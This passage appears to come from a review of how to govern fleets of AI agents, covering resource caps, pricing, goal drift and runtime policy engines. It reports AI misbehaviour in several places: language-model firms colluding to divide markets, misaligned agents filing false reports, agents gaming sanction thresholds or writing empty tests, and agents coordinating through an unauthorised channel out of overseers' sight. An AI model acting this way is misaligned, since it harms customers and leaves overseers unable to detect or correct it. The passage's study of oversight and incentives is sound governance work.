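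More information does not always have this effect, especially when it is about what other agents have just done. In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, Ilami and Heydari (2026) had ten copies of a small model play a bar-attendance game and see some of one another's past choices. Group welfare tended to fall as agents saw more of these choices. For a fixed number of observation links, welfare was lowest when the links formed two tight clusters joined by a bridge. Ilami and Heydari tested only one model and don't claim the pattern holds for others.

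### Capping numbers or adding capacity

Johnson treats C/N as the one number that determines whether sophistication helps, and notes that operators can know it before deployment. The ratio is useful, but operators should compare it with how often their agents request the resource, not with 0.5. A ratio of 0.2 may be enough for agents that request a charging point 10% of the time, but 0.8 is too low for agents that request one 90% of the time.

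When average demand is below capacity and agents choose independently, a larger fleet with the same C/N overloads the resource less often. This does not hold if their choices are correlated, as in the earlier example of 10,000 agents. A pilot with a few agents at the planned C/N can therefore be a poor guide to the full fleet's risk of overload.

A cap on the number of agents raises C/N without new equipment. How strict the cap should be depends on what happens during an overload. A server with two places that rejects excess requests still serves two agents, but a radio channel where colliding messages destroy one another may serve none. The next table assumes two places and independent agents that each try half the time.

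| Agents admitted | C/N | Rounds overloaded | Average served, if only the excess is rejected | Average served, if overload blocks everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 13% | 1.38 | 1.13 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 31% | 1.63 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 50% | 1.78 | 0.78 |
| 7 | 0.29 | 77% | 1.93 | 0.38 |

If an overloaded resource rejects only the excess agents, a cap on how many are admitted reduces the work done, and the reason to have one would be to avoid repeated attempts. If an overload blocks everyone, admitting three agents serves almost three times as many agents per round as admitting seven. In both cases, a cap that eliminates overload leaves half the capacity unused.

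The overload rate can also be low even when some agents get nothing. Mori and Johnson found three agents that went 100 rounds without getting the resource. Such agents don't trigger an overload alarm because they rarely request it.

Adding capacity keeps every agent in service, but it reduces overload only if demand doesn't grow to match. If seven independent agents each request a place half the time, increasing the number of places from two to four cuts overload from 77% of rounds to 23%. But if the agents start with a request rate of 2/7 and double it to 4/7 when the places double, overload rises slightly, from 32% to 36%, although twice as many agents can be served at once.

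## How does allocating resources steer a fleet?

A cap limits how many agents compete for a resource, but an allocator still has to decide which agents get it and how much each one gets. The allocator can be a person or a scheduling program. Allocation methods differ mainly in how much information the allocator needs.

| Instrument | What the allocator must know | How it typically fails |
|---|---|---|
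| Cap on the number of agents | Capacity, and how often agents ask | Demand per agent rises, or users hide extra agents behind extra accounts |
| Quota or rate limit per agent | Capacity, and roughly what each agent needs | Some agents leave their share unused while others run short |
| Priority rule | Which work is more urgent | Users label everything urgent, or low-priority work never runs |
| Lottery | Capacity, and who is applying | Trivial work displaces valuable work |
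| Price | How demand responds to the price | Agents misjudge what the resource is worth to them, or one agent ends up with nearly all of it |
| Direct assignment | Every waiting job, and current capacity | The allocator acts on outdated information, or breaks down and stops all the work |

*Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*, by Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, distinguishes hard constraints, such as a fixed computing budget or a permission system, from soft ones, such as a cost for using computing power. A properly enforced hard constraint holds no matter how much an agent would gain by breaking it, but a cost works only if the agent responds to it as the allocator expects.

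A hard limit on each agent doesn't control how the agents' choices combine. Suppose 100 agents may each send ten requests a minute. If they send all 1,000 in the same second, the server may fail even though every agent has kept to its limit. Engineers commonly add random delays to repeated requests to avoid such surges. Ezaki and colleagues liken this practice to giving agents different inputs or roles.

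Equal quotas can also waste a resource that jobs need in large amounts. If two agents share 60 units of computing and each has a job that needs 40, neither can finish with a quota of 30, but one can finish if it gets 40.

A lottery requires less knowledge, but it rewards agents that enter more than once. If ten agents each enter once for one place, each has a 10% chance. If one of them enters under ten names instead, its chance rises to 10 in 19, or 53%. Hyland and colleagues list this use of false identities, known as a Sybil attack, among the problems that also affect auctions and voting. A lottery may also come too late. In the two-server experiment, server B was already idle by the time a lottery chose which of the nine requests server A would accept.

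### The shadow price

A price is supposed to need less central knowledge, because each agent compares the price with what the resource is worth to it. Qian calculates that worth from a logarithmic value function. Suppose an agent has several goals and spends an amount eᵢ of some resource on goal i, which has weight kᵢ. The value it gets is

V = Σ kᵢ ln eᵢ.

The logarithm builds in diminishing returns, since going from 10 units to 20 adds as much value as going from 100 to 200. One more unit spent on goal i adds about kᵢ/eᵢ. If this were higher for one goal than for another, the agent could gain by moving resources between them, so at the best split kᵢ/eᵢ has the same value λ for every goal. Then eᵢ = kᵢ/λ. These amounts must add up to the agent's budget E, so

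λ = K/E,

where K is the sum of the agent's weights. This λ is the shadow price, or what one more unit is worth to the agent at its present allocation. An agent with weights of 2 and 1 and a budget of 30 spends 20 units on the first goal and 10 on the second, and an extra unit is worth 0.1 to it in either use.

If two agents have total weights of 3 and 1 and 30 units each, their shadow prices are 0.1 and 0.033, so an extra unit adds more value with the first agent. If units move from the second agent to the first until the shadow prices are equal, the agents end with 45 and 15 units, and both prices are 1/15, or 0.067.

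Qian concludes that agents with different goals can coordinate through such a price without anyone comparing their goals. In this account, value depends on each agent's goals, but price is a single number they all agree on.

The example doesn't support this. If we multiply the second agent's weights by ten, it still divides any given budget the same way, because only the proportions between its weights affect the division. But its shadow price rises from 0.033 to 0.33, and equalising the prices now gives the first agent 13.8 units and the second 46.2, even though we changed only the unit in which we wrote down the second agent's goals. Equalising shadow prices is the same calculation as maximising the sum of the two agents' values, which is the kind of comparison Qian wants to avoid.

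The second agent also has no reason to give up 15 units, since it gets nothing in return. A payment solves both problems. Suppose both agents measure value in credits that they can spend, and a unit of computing costs 1/15 of a credit. The first agent buys 15 units for 1 credit and gains 3 ln(45/30), or 1.22 credits' worth of value. The second loses 0.69 and receives 1, so both are better off.

Payment also makes exaggeration expensive. If the second agent acted as if its weight were 10, the price would rise to 0.217 and it would spend 3.5 credits on about 16 units that were worth only 0.43 credits to it in total. This works because credits are a common unit. But an agent that has run out of credits can't buy anything, however important its work is, so the initial distribution of credits matters.

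A company that owns the whole fleet doesn't need payments. It can set the weights itself, for example by estimating what each job earns. Setting them means comparing the agents' goals directly, which is reasonable because the goals are the company's own.

### Fair shares

Baser, Kale and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Resource Allocation for Fleet Intelligence*, use accuracy as the common unit. Their method, Fair-Synergy, divides a cloud server's computing power among machines that also have some of their own. If machine i has ρᵢ⁰ units of its own and receives ρᵢ from the cloud, its accuracy is modelled as

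Uᵢ = (ρᵢ⁰ + ρᵢ)^γᵢ,

where γᵢ is between 0 and 1 and is higher for harder tasks, on which extra computing goes on helping for longer. The method maximises total accuracy. As with shadow prices, an extra unit must then be worth the same to every machine that receives a share, so γᵢ/(ρᵢ⁰ + ρᵢ)^(1 − γᵢ) is equal across them.

Suppose two machines have 1 and 2 units of their own and the cloud has 5 to give. If both tasks have a γ of 0.5, the first machine gets 3 units and the second gets 2, so each has 4. If the second machine's γ rises to 0.6, the shares become 1.7 and 3.3. At 0.8, the second machine gets all 5. Baser and colleagues describe fairness as preventing any one agent from monopolising the cloud, but their formula guarantees only that no other division would give a higher total.

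The shares in the example also depend heavily on γ, which Baser and colleagues estimate by fitting curves to data on how each machine's accuracy improves with resources. An agent that could make its work look harder than it was would get a larger share.

In simulations with image-recognition models, Fair-Synergy outperformed other methods by about 6% to 25% when machines were running models and by about 10% to 11% when training them. Stricter rules that put the worst-off machine first did better for that machine. The wider tests used old image and text classifiers, none of which was an AI agent in the sense used here. A classifier's accuracy tends to rise smoothly with computing power, but a coding agent that runs out of budget before finishing may produce nothing useful. Qian's logarithmic value function has the same limitation.

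### What did pricing add in tests?

Qian tested pricing on the four small models described earlier. Each model's "price" was a weight that a central program calculated, and no model paid anything. Growth is measured in nats on decisions held back for testing.

| Allocation | Growth per decision | Growth per second of computing |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest model alone | 1.423 | 0.243 |
| Priced fleet | 1.328 | 0.328 |
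| Equal weights | 1.315 | – |
| Weakest model alone | 0.915 | 0.531 |

In the last column, the priced fleet used different weights, which also took each model's computing time into account.

Pricing beat equal weights by only 0.013 nats on 52 decisions, which is too little to show that it works better, and the strongest model alone beat both. Qian's explanation is that the four models tended to succeed and fail together. Spreading a budget helps most when agents do well at different times. Suppose two agents' budgets alternately double and halve, one doubling whenever the other halves. Left alone, each budget returns to its starting size every two rounds. If the operator instead splits the combined budget equally between the agents before each round, the total grows by 25% a round.

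Qian emphasises that the priced fleet did better per second of computing than the strongest model. But the weakest model did much better than either, so an operator who cared only about growth per second should have used it alone. That might suit someone with too little computing time for all their decisions, but not someone with one important decision, because running the weakest model again on the same question adds no information.

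Qian also tried pricing in the larger ten-model test, where different models were strongest on different tasks. The pricing rule chose models by information per unit of cost. When cost was measured in tokens, as Qian had specified in advance, pricing tied with an engineer's rule that sent each question to the model most accurate on that kind of task. The two rules picked the same model because token counts varied by a factor of only about 1.2.

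After seeing this result, Qian tried two other measures of cost, running time and an estimate of the computation used. Pricing beat the engineer's rule on both, but that rule ignored cost. Against a rule that divided accuracy by cost, pricing did slightly worse on running time and tied exactly on computation. Qian accepts that pricing only matched a cost-aware engineer. Pricing also beat taking turns and equal weighting throughout, so an operator with no routing rule might gain from it. But a central program made the choices in all these comparisons, so they are evidence about routing rules, not markets.

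### When the best-informed agent takes the pool

Qian did run a live market, in the betting experiment with Claude Opus 4.8 described earlier. The best-informed agent ended up with the shared pool. In four of the five ladders of agents, wealth followed the order of the agents' information.

Small differences between agents are enough to cause this, because two agents' growth rates differ by as much as their information does. Suppose one agent predicts a fair coin with 80% accuracy and another with 75%. Their predictions carry 0.28 and 0.19 bits of information per round, so the first agent's wealth relative to the second's doubles about every 11 rounds. Starting from equal budgets, the first agent will typically hold about 99.8% of the pool after 100 rounds.

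This is a good result if the second agent has only part of the first one's information, but a poor one if it has different information. If the two make independent errors, together they have 0.40 bits of information, so a fleet that acts only on the first agent's predictions loses about 30% of that. The exclusive-or pair described earlier would do worse, because both agents would lose their budgets to any informed rival.

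The market therefore selects agents for what they know individually rather than for what they add to the others. To keep perception diversity, an operator could reserve part of the budget for agents with different data, or reward agents for improving the fleet's combined prediction. Dividing the pool equally again after each round would also prevent a takeover, but it takes resources from the agents that have just done best. If one agent is better at everything, as the strongest of the four small models nearly was, equal division loses more than it gains.

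### Price against assignment

In the two-server experiment, a price can improve only slightly on what well-informed agents would do without one, even though crowding at a popular server seems like a natural reason to charge.

In the last round, nine jobs remain, with room for six at A and two at B. An efficient split sends seven requests to A and two to B. Ezaki and colleagues point out that no agent can then gain by switching. An agent at A has a 6/7 chance of success, which would fall to 2/3 if it switched to B. An agent at B is certain to succeed, and its chance would fall to 3/4 if it switched to A. The efficient split is therefore already an equilibrium, and no fee is necessary to sustain it. But any of 36 pairs of agents could be the two that go to B, and agents that can't communicate have no way to settle on the same pair.

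If the agents knew the capacities and how many agents remained, and all chose at random with the same probability, in equilibrium each would choose A 81% of the time. Together they would finish 7.29 jobs on average, while the most that independent agents can expect to finish is 7.40. The payoffs imply that a fee on each request to A, equal to about 15% of the value of a finished job, would raise the average to that maximum, a gain of 0.11 jobs. A scheduler that sent seven agents to A and two to B would get eight jobs finished.

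A fee might do more for the four models that sent nearly every request to A. But all the agents in a group would see the same fee, so it could send all nine to B. The figures for a fee are calculated from the payoffs, and we don't yet know how these models would respond to one.

Assignment has its own weakness, because the scheduler needs an up-to-date report that A is working again. If it had relied on the outdated status report, it would have sent two jobs to B and none to A, and finished two. Ezaki and colleagues suggest testing an AI coordinator against a simple scheduler when both receive late reports.

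Pricing is more useful when agents know something that the scheduler doesn't. Suppose there are nine jobs but only eight places, and one job is worth $100 while the others are worth $1 each. A scheduler that can't tell them apart will leave out $12 of work on average. An auction would leave out $1 of work, provided that the agents know what their jobs are worth and bid accordingly.

### Do agents know what to bid?

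*MarketBench* (Fradkin and Krishnan, 2026) tested whether models can predict their own performance well enough to take part in a market. Six models read 93 software tasks and forecast their chance of solving each one and the number of tokens they would need. Each model solved between 75% and 81% of the tasks, but their average forecasts of success ranged from 61% to 93%. Gemini 3 Pro Preview forecast about 1,800 tokens per task and used about 56,000.

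Fradkin and Krishnan turned these forecasts into bids. A model received its payment only if it succeeded, and the formula included a $2 penalty for failure. A model with a probability p of success breaks even if its payment is

(token cost + $2 × (1 − p)) / p.

Gemini and GPT-5.2 both solved 80.6% of the tasks, which implies a bid of about 48 cents before token costs. But Gemini forecast a 92.9% chance of success on average, which implies a bid of 15 cents, and GPT-5.2 forecast 63.2%, which implies $1.16. In the simulation, each model bid separately against a maximum price drawn at random between zero and $1. Gemini won 84.6% of its auctions and GPT-5.2 won 5.4%.

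The simulation used a second-price rule, under which a bid affects whether the bidder wins but not how much it is paid. Bidders therefore gain nothing by misstating their costs, but the rule can't correct honest mistakes, which is what both models made. *Test-Time Compute Games* (2026) proposes a second-price auction among companies that sell access to models. That auction also depends on accurate estimates, because each company must predict the quality its model will deliver. In theory the auction always increases total welfare, but in some simulated settings the companies ended up worse off.

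Giving models a summary of their past results made their forecasts in *MarketBench* more accurate, but their average simulated profit fell from 8.5 to 8.2 cents per task.

Agents may also trade badly even when they know what a good is worth. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) repeated classic economics experiments on double auctions, in which buyers and sellers both post offers, with language models in place of people. Prices approached equilibrium more slowly than in human markets or not at all, and goods were less likely to end up with the traders who valued them most. Behaviour varied between model families, and between buyers and sellers. Auctions also depend on competition, but the selling agents in Anthropic's experiment matched one another's prices even without a private channel.

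*Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (2026) reports the most favourable result. In a simulated market for news research, agents with access to different data sold their services to one another, all running on a small model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Replacing a single agent on this model with the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview improved accuracy, and the market achieved 82% of that improvement at about a tenth of the larger model's cost, including the cost of running the market. The task should suit a market because the agents had different information. The 82% figure comes from comparing many small agents with one large model, so it doesn't show whether the auction did better than a scheduler would have done with the same agents.

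Fradkin and Krishnan compared a market with central assignment on 50 software tasks. In the market, six models submitted bids and the operator scored them. Under central assignment, GPT-5.2-pro read the tasks and assigned the work. Assignment solved 27 tasks and the market solved 23, partly because Gemini's confident bids won it work that other models would have done better. But an earlier run of the same market had solved 29, so these results don't show which method is better. The models are also no longer current, and newer ones may judge their own abilities more accurately.

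A central assigner has to see every job and control every agent, so a fault or a takeover would affect the whole fleet. These scores don't capture that risk. Hyland and colleagues recommend giving assigners narrow powers and published rules, having several of them check one another, and sending decisions that affect safety to a person or a certified system.

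## Do incentives work better than closer oversight?

Giving successful agents more resources also changes which agents later make up most of the fleet. In Qian's betting experiment, the best-informed agent took the shared pool. If agents also differ in their goals, the same process can change what the fleet pursues even though no individual agent changes.

Suppose a company splits its computing budget equally between coding agents that test their work and coding agents that skip tests to finish sooner. Its managers reward speed, so the budget for the agents that skip tests grows by 10% a week, while the other stays the same. After ten weeks, the agents that skip tests have 72% of the total budget, but a test of any single agent would still give the same result as on the first day.

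The company could change what it rewards, or watch the agents more closely and correct them. Qian argues for changing the rewards first, based on a formula for how far a fleet's goal drifts.

### How selection moves a fleet's goal

Let the number kₐ stand for agent a's goal, with 0 for an agent that always tests its work and 1 for an agent that never does. If wₐ is the agent's share of the fleet's resources, the fleet's overall goal is the weighted average

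k̄ = Σ wₐkₐ.

Let Gₐ be the growth rate of the agent's resources and Ḡ the weighted average growth rate. An agent's share rises when it grows faster than average, so wₐ changes at the rate wₐ(Gₐ − Ḡ). If the goals stay fixed, only the shares move, and

rate of change of k̄ = Σ wₐ(Gₐ − Ḡ)kₐ = Cov(k, G).

This is a form of Price's equation, which George Price published in 1970 to describe natural selection. The average goal moves towards whichever goals are correlated with faster growth.

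Qian then assumes that growth rises in a straight line with the goal, so that Gₐ = Ḡ + g(kₐ − k̄). The slope g, called the reward pull, is how much faster resources grow per unit of difference in the goal. The covariance then equals V × g, where V, called goal dispersion, is the weighted variance of the goals. In the coding example, V starts at 0.25 and g is about 0.095 a week, so k̄ rises by 0.024 in the first week. This matches the rise in budget share from 50% to 52.4%.

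Now suppose an overseer pulls every agent's goal towards a target k*, with strength γ. The overall rate of change becomes Vg − γ(k̄ − k*), and the fleet settles where the two forces cancel:

k̄ − k* = Vg/γ.

| Change | Dispersion V | Reward pull g | Control γ | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Double the control | 0.2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.05 |
| Halve the reward pull | 0.2 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.05 |
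| Remove the reward pull | 0.2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Qian concludes that incentive design is the cheaper half of alignment, because control only counteracts drift, while removing the pull of the incentives ends it. The formula supports a weaker claim. Halving the pull reduces the gap as much as doubling the control does, and the formula doesn't include the cost of either. Incentives have an advantage only if the company can remove the pull completely, which requires knowing exactly what its rewards favour.

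The formula also treats the dispersion V as fixed, although an overseer who pulls every agent towards one target makes the agents more alike. If new differences keep arising at a constant rate, V settles at a level inversely proportional to the strength of control, γ. Doubling γ then cuts the gap to a quarter instead of a half, so oversight would work better than the table shows.

Oversight could also do worse. If skipping tests becomes so common that managers judge every agent by the speed of those that do, the pull away from the target grows as the fleet drifts. Qian shows that the fleet settles only if γ is larger than the rate at which Vg rises with k̄, and otherwise keeps moving away from the target.

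### What happened when Qian tested the formula?

Qian tested the formula on populations of agents running on Claude Opus 4.8, after smaller models had failed to respond to rewards and control in the way the formula requires. The plan, fixed in advance, required a goal dispersion of at least 5.31, but the highest in 72 runs was 4.85. The agents' goals converged, and when Qian changed the rewards or the control, a population either kept its shared goal or switched abruptly to a different one.

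Qian therefore withdrew the formula as a description of real agents. The runs did not test it, because the conditions it assumes never occurred. The algebra still follows from its assumptions, and Qian acknowledges it is textbook control theory. Price's equation still holds for any fleet whose agents keep their goals while their shares of resources change. But the experiment suggests that a whole population may settle on the same wrong goal, which is a different danger from gradual drift.

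One result does favour incentives. Near the point where populations switched goals, lowering the reward for deviating brought every run to the target, while stronger control had no effect. Qian labels this finding exploratory because it was not among the planned tests. It comes from one model and one way of applying control, so it justifies running a proper test but not yet cutting oversight.

### Written principles and enforced sanctions

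Stronger evidence comes from an experiment that changed the rules of a market. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, had two language models each run a firm that could make two products. In every round, each firm chose how much of each product to make, and prices fell as total output rose. Economists call this a Cournot market. Each firm could make one of the products for $40 a unit instead of $50. The firms couldn't send each other messages, but they saw past quantities, prices and profits.

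The market comes from an earlier study by Lin and colleagues, in which a product's price started at $100 and fell by 50 cents for every unit the firms made. Firms that compete independently in this market earn about $1,440 each per round. If each firm makes only the product it can make more cheaply and leaves the other to its rival, each earns $1,800. Dividing the market therefore earns each firm about $360 more per round, at the expense of their customers.

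Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared three conditions:

- **No governance:** the firms' only instruction was to maximise profit.
- **Written principles:** each prompt also contained a notice that prohibited collusion, market division and restricting output, and warned that someone might monitor the firm's decisions. Nobody enforced it.
- **Enforced sanctions:** a program checked the public market data for signs of collusion. It issued warnings, then fines of 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, and finally suspensions. Firms could regain good standing by making both products again.

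The researchers rated collusion from 0 (none) to 4 (severe) by comparing each market with independent competition. The rating was higher the more the firms specialised and the more one firm dominated each product, and complete division of the market counted as severe. They ran GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash against copies of themselves and against one another, with 90 runs per condition.

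| | No governance | Written principles | Enforced sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion rating | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Average total profit | $79,829 | $76,711 | $66,815 |

Sanctions reduced collusion in all six pairings of models. The written principles had mixed effects. The average rating fell from 3.20 to 2.40 when both firms ran on Grok-4 Fast, but rose from 2.93 to 3.60 when both ran on GPT-5 Mini.

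The threat of a fine was rarely enough on its own. The program took action in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions.

The experiment probably overstates the benefit to customers. The program penalised specialisation and concentration, which the collusion rating also measures, so a firm could improve its rating by avoiding both, whether or not prices fell. Total profit was 16% lower than without governance, but the fines may account for part of that drop.

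The sanctioned firms also received more guidance. Their prompts showed their current standing and advised them to diversify in every round, while the firms with written principles saw the same general notice throughout. A condition with this feedback but no fines would show how much of the improvement came from the fines.

### Incentives need detection

An obvious reply is that a fine works only if someone detects the violation, and detection is oversight. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues include this in their own condition for deterrence:

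pS ≥ Δπ,

where p is the chance that evidence of collusion leads to a sanction, S is the expected cost of that sanction and Δπ is the extra profit from colluding. In the market above, Δπ is about $360. If the only risk is a single fine of 35%, or $630, the chance of getting caught has to be at least 56%. A fine of 100% lowers the necessary chance to 20%. If nobody is watching, no fine is large enough.

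The experiment compares a written rule with monitoring that has consequences, so it doesn't show that incentives can replace oversight. The monitoring was fairly light, though. Ordinary code read quantities and market shares, and nobody had to inspect a model's reasoning or approve its decisions. An operator can do the same wherever the harm shows up in something easy to measure. Skipped tests are easy to count, for example, but someone would have to look at the code itself to find bad design decisions.

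Oversight that leaves the incentive in place can fail too, as when Anthropic's selling agents still matched prices without any direct channel.

Agents can also game a sanction. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that firms might learn to stay just inside fixed thresholds, and their settings leave room for this. To regain good standing, firms had to bring a concentration index (the sum of the squared market shares) down to 0.65. A 77–23 split of a product passes with 0.646, but it would count as moderate collusion on the study's scale. Independent competition would give a split of about 64–36. The separate check on specialisation might still catch the 77–23 split. An operator could also audit prices, but that would mean more oversight.

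Incentives also depend on agents responding to payoffs, which some models do poorly. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) tested 12 open-weight models on a bargaining game in which one agent offers another a share of 100 points. Normally, both get nothing if the second agent rejects the offer. When that agent instead got 40 points for rejecting, it should have turned down anything lower. Only one model correctly adjusted the lowest offer it would accept. Two moved theirs part of the way, and two moved theirs in the wrong direction. The model that adjusted correctly was the only one trained to reason, so the larger reasoning models in commercial use may do better, but an operator should check before relying on fines.

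### When agents punish one another

Agents in a fleet often see more of one another's work than a central monitor does, so an operator might want them to detect rule-breaking. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) tested this in simulations of social media marketing, competing chatbots and a shared fishery. The researchers made half of the agents misaligned by training them on unrelated bad examples, such as insecure code. Any agent could report another for breaking the rules, and under the simplest system a single report removed the accused agent.

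In the marketing and chatbot simulations, the misaligned agents filed false reports against competitors, and the system removed good agents nearly as fast as bad ones. In the fishery, misaligned agents reported mostly real violations. Overfishing by others reduced their own catch, so accurate reports were in their interest.

The most consistent of the five systems gave each agent a reputation as a reporter:

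reputation = (2 + v) / [3 + v + k(1 + 2 + … + f)],

where v is the number of its reports that a small model has confirmed, f is the number that the model has rejected, and k sets how heavily a false report counts. With k = 3, a new agent starts at 0.67. One confirmed report raises this to 0.75, one false report lowers it to 0.33, and a second false report lowers it to 0.17. Reports from agents with a low reputation count for less and eventually do not trigger a check. Across 12 combinations of simulation and type of bad agent, this system came first or second in 11. It reduced the burden of checking in most of them, but it still depended on a checker that agents could not easily fool.

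Direct punishment has done worse. Bin Tareaf also ran a game in which four agents decide how much to contribute to a common pool and can then spend points to penalise one another. The option to punish raises contributions in human experiments, but it lowered final contributions in four of the nine language models that allowed a comparison. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) also reports a slight fall, and found that agents that contributed more received more punishment, which makes contributing less attractive.

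Letting agents write their own rules has had mixed results. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), groups that could write and enforce rules for a shared resource survived intact 22.5 percentage points more often when the resource was abundant, but had no such advantage when it could not support everyone.

*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) compared several kinds of rules in one market. Eighteen self-interested agents traded goods over 200 rounds, and any agent could take a partner's goods without delivering its own. From round 51, agents that always cheated joined the market. The table shows the honest agents' average total gain.

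| Rule | Gain |
|---|---|
| A neutral program carries out both sides of a trade | 1,556 |
| A regulator adapted from *Institutional AI* | 1,288 |
| Communication only | 1,209 |
| Agents pay to punish others | 685 |

Ng and Shen ran each condition only once, so the 7% gain from the regulator could be chance. The regulator made no difference in the first 50 rounds and helped only after the cheaters joined. Agents were reluctant to pay for punishment that would benefit everyone else.

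The neutral program did best because two agents that both use it cannot cheat each other. This is a hard constraint, so nobody has to detect violations or set fines. The company in the coding example could similarly have its software reject code without tests, although an agent could still write tests that check nothing.

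## Who can apply rules to a whole fleet?

A company can have its software reject untested code because the company controls every agent that submits code. Quotas, fines and monitoring likewise depend on someone who can impose them on all the agents involved. A single company has that power over its own agents, and the difficulty is writing rules for what they do together.

In *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) propose enforcing such rules at run time, while the agents work. A program called a policy engine would intercept every action an agent proposes and check it before it takes effect. The proposal is conceptual, and the paper includes no experiments. Two of the three authors work at Kyvvu, which makes the software they use as an example.

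### Rules about sequences of actions

Ordinary permissions apply to one kind of action at a time. An agent that may read the customer database and may send email has everything it needs to email the database to a stranger. To catch this, a rule has to consider what the agent has already done, which Kaptein and colleagues call its path. They write each rule as a policy function,

π(A, P, s*, Σ) → a number from 0 to 1.

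Here A is the agent's identity, including its owner and registered purpose, P is its path so far, and s* is the action it proposes. Σ is the shared state, a ledger of facts about all the agents, such as which agents have read which data. The result is the probability that the action would break the rule. The same inputs always give the same result, so an auditor can reproduce each decision.

For example, a rule against data leaks might return zero for any action that keeps data inside the company. For an action that sends data outside, it divides the sensitivity level of the most sensitive data the agent has read by the highest possible level. If the agent's most sensitive file is level 3 on a five-level scale, the rule returns 0.6 when the agent tries to email a client. Ordinary permissions are policy functions that use only the agent's identity and the type of action. An instruction in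 the prompt isn't a policy function, because it makes a bad action less likely but can't stop it.

If several rules apply, the engine combines their results into a score,

v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)(1 − π₃)…

Depending on the score, the system allows the action, pauses it (to ask a person, for example), or blocks it and ends the task. The score is the chance that the action breaks at least one rule, if the rules are independent. If 20 rules each return a 5% chance of violation, the score is 64%, even if all 20 depend on the same feature of the action and the true chance is 5%. Kaptein and colleagues recommend running a new rule for a while without enforcing it, to see what it would block.

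### Keeping two clients' secrets apart

Some rules depend on the ledger because no single agent's path contains the violation. Suppose a consultancy advises Red and Blue, two rivals bidding for the same contract. Agent 1 works on Red's bid and agent 2 on Blue's. Agent 3 writes market reports and may ask either of them for help.

1. Agent 1 reads Red's planned price, and the ledger marks agent 1 "Red".
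2. Agent 3 asks agent 1 what a realistic price would be. The answer may reflect Red's plans, so the ledger marks agent 3 "Red" as well.
3. Agent 3 proposes to ask agent 2 the same question. The ledger has marked agent 2 "Blue", so the rule returns 1 and the engine blocks the request.

Every agent here has stayed within its permissions. Agent 3 has not opened either client's files, and agent 2 has had no contact with Red's data. A monitor that checked each agent separately would find nothing wrong.

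The rule works only if marks pass from agent to agent. Kaptein and colleagues suggest that marks should pass back to an agent that delegates work, but leave open when else they should pass. If marks pass too freely, they bar agents from harmless work. For example, agent 3 would carry Red's mark even if agent 1 had answered with a published price. The consultancy could then start a fresh, unmarked copy of agent 3, as long as the new copy doesn't read what the old one wrote.

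### A budget for violations

The company also sets a limit, B, on the expected number of running tasks that end in a violation. Within that limit, the engine should maximise the value of the work completed, because with a limit alone it could succeed by blocking everything. If B is 0.1 and 1,000 tasks are running, the average probability of a violation per task can be at most 0.01%. If the fleet doubles, that figure halves. Deciding which tasks to stop once the fleet reaches the limit is another allocation problem, which Kaptein and colleagues leave to the company.

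The expected number of violations doesn't show how many could happen at once, just as the average demand for a shared machine doesn't show the peak. A fleet with a 10% chance of one violation and a fleet with a 0.1% chance of 100 simultaneous violations both use up a budget of 0.1 expected violations. A company that runs many copies of one model would need a separate limit on simultaneous violations.

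The budget can also miss a violation, because it counts only the score at a task's last step. Under the data-leak rule, an agent that emails confidential data and then saves a harmless note finishes with a score of zero. Counting the highest score along the path would avoid this.

### What the engine costs

Every check delays an action. Kaptein and colleagues expect the checks to take little time compared with the model's own responses, but have not yet measured this. Waiting for a person to approve an action can take much longer. If the engine fails, the company must either stop all its agents or let them run unchecked.

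The scores also need to be calibrated, so that about 70% of the actions that score 0.7 turn out to be violations. Testing this requires a large set of past actions that people have judged, which does not yet exist. Kyvvu's software therefore treats scores as measures of severity, so a budget of 0.1 no longer represents a number of violations.

Finally, the ledger has to be complete, current and secure. In Kyvvu's software, updates take time to spread. If agent 3 questions both colleagues at almost the same moment, the engine may approve the second request before the mark from the first appears. Making agents wait for every update would prevent this but add more delay. Security matters because an attacker who took over the engine could approve anything.

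Agents that can write and run code may also act through channels the engine doesn't monitor, which would make the ledger wrong without anyone knowing. In March 2026, Kaptein and colleagues assumed that current agents would not plan around the engine, an assumption they considered reasonable but fragile. It looks weaker since the Hugging Face incident that July, when agents coordinated through a channel their operator had not authorised.

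### Where one organisation's power ends

The engine can govern only agents whose actions pass through it. Reid and colleagues use three tiers to describe what happens as agents from other organisations join in. They also name four governance practices that become harder to apply at every tier, but for different reasons.

| | One organisation | Several under agreed rules | Open environment |
|---|---|---|---|
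| Who can see the whole fleet? | The organisation | Nobody, unless members share data with a common monitor | Nobody |
| Who can change how agents share resources? | The organisation | Whoever runs the shared platform | Nobody; each organisation can only limit its own agents |
| Who can change how diverse the agents are? | The organisation | Each member, for its own agents | Each organisation, for its own agents |
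| Attribution (finding who caused an outcome) | Records are spread across many agents | Each member's records stop at its own boundary | Many agents have no verifiable identity |
| Authorisation (keeping agents within their mandate) | An agent may act on a request from one that lacks permission | An agent may close a deal its owner no longer wants | Copies of an agent may run on without anyone's permission |
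| Oversight (people following events and stepping in) | Agents act faster than people can review | No member sees patterns across the population | Messages may become unreadable to people |
| Evaluation (testing whether the system is fit for use) | Agents that pass alone may fail together | No member can test everyone's agents together | Unknown agents may hide what they can do |

#### One organisation

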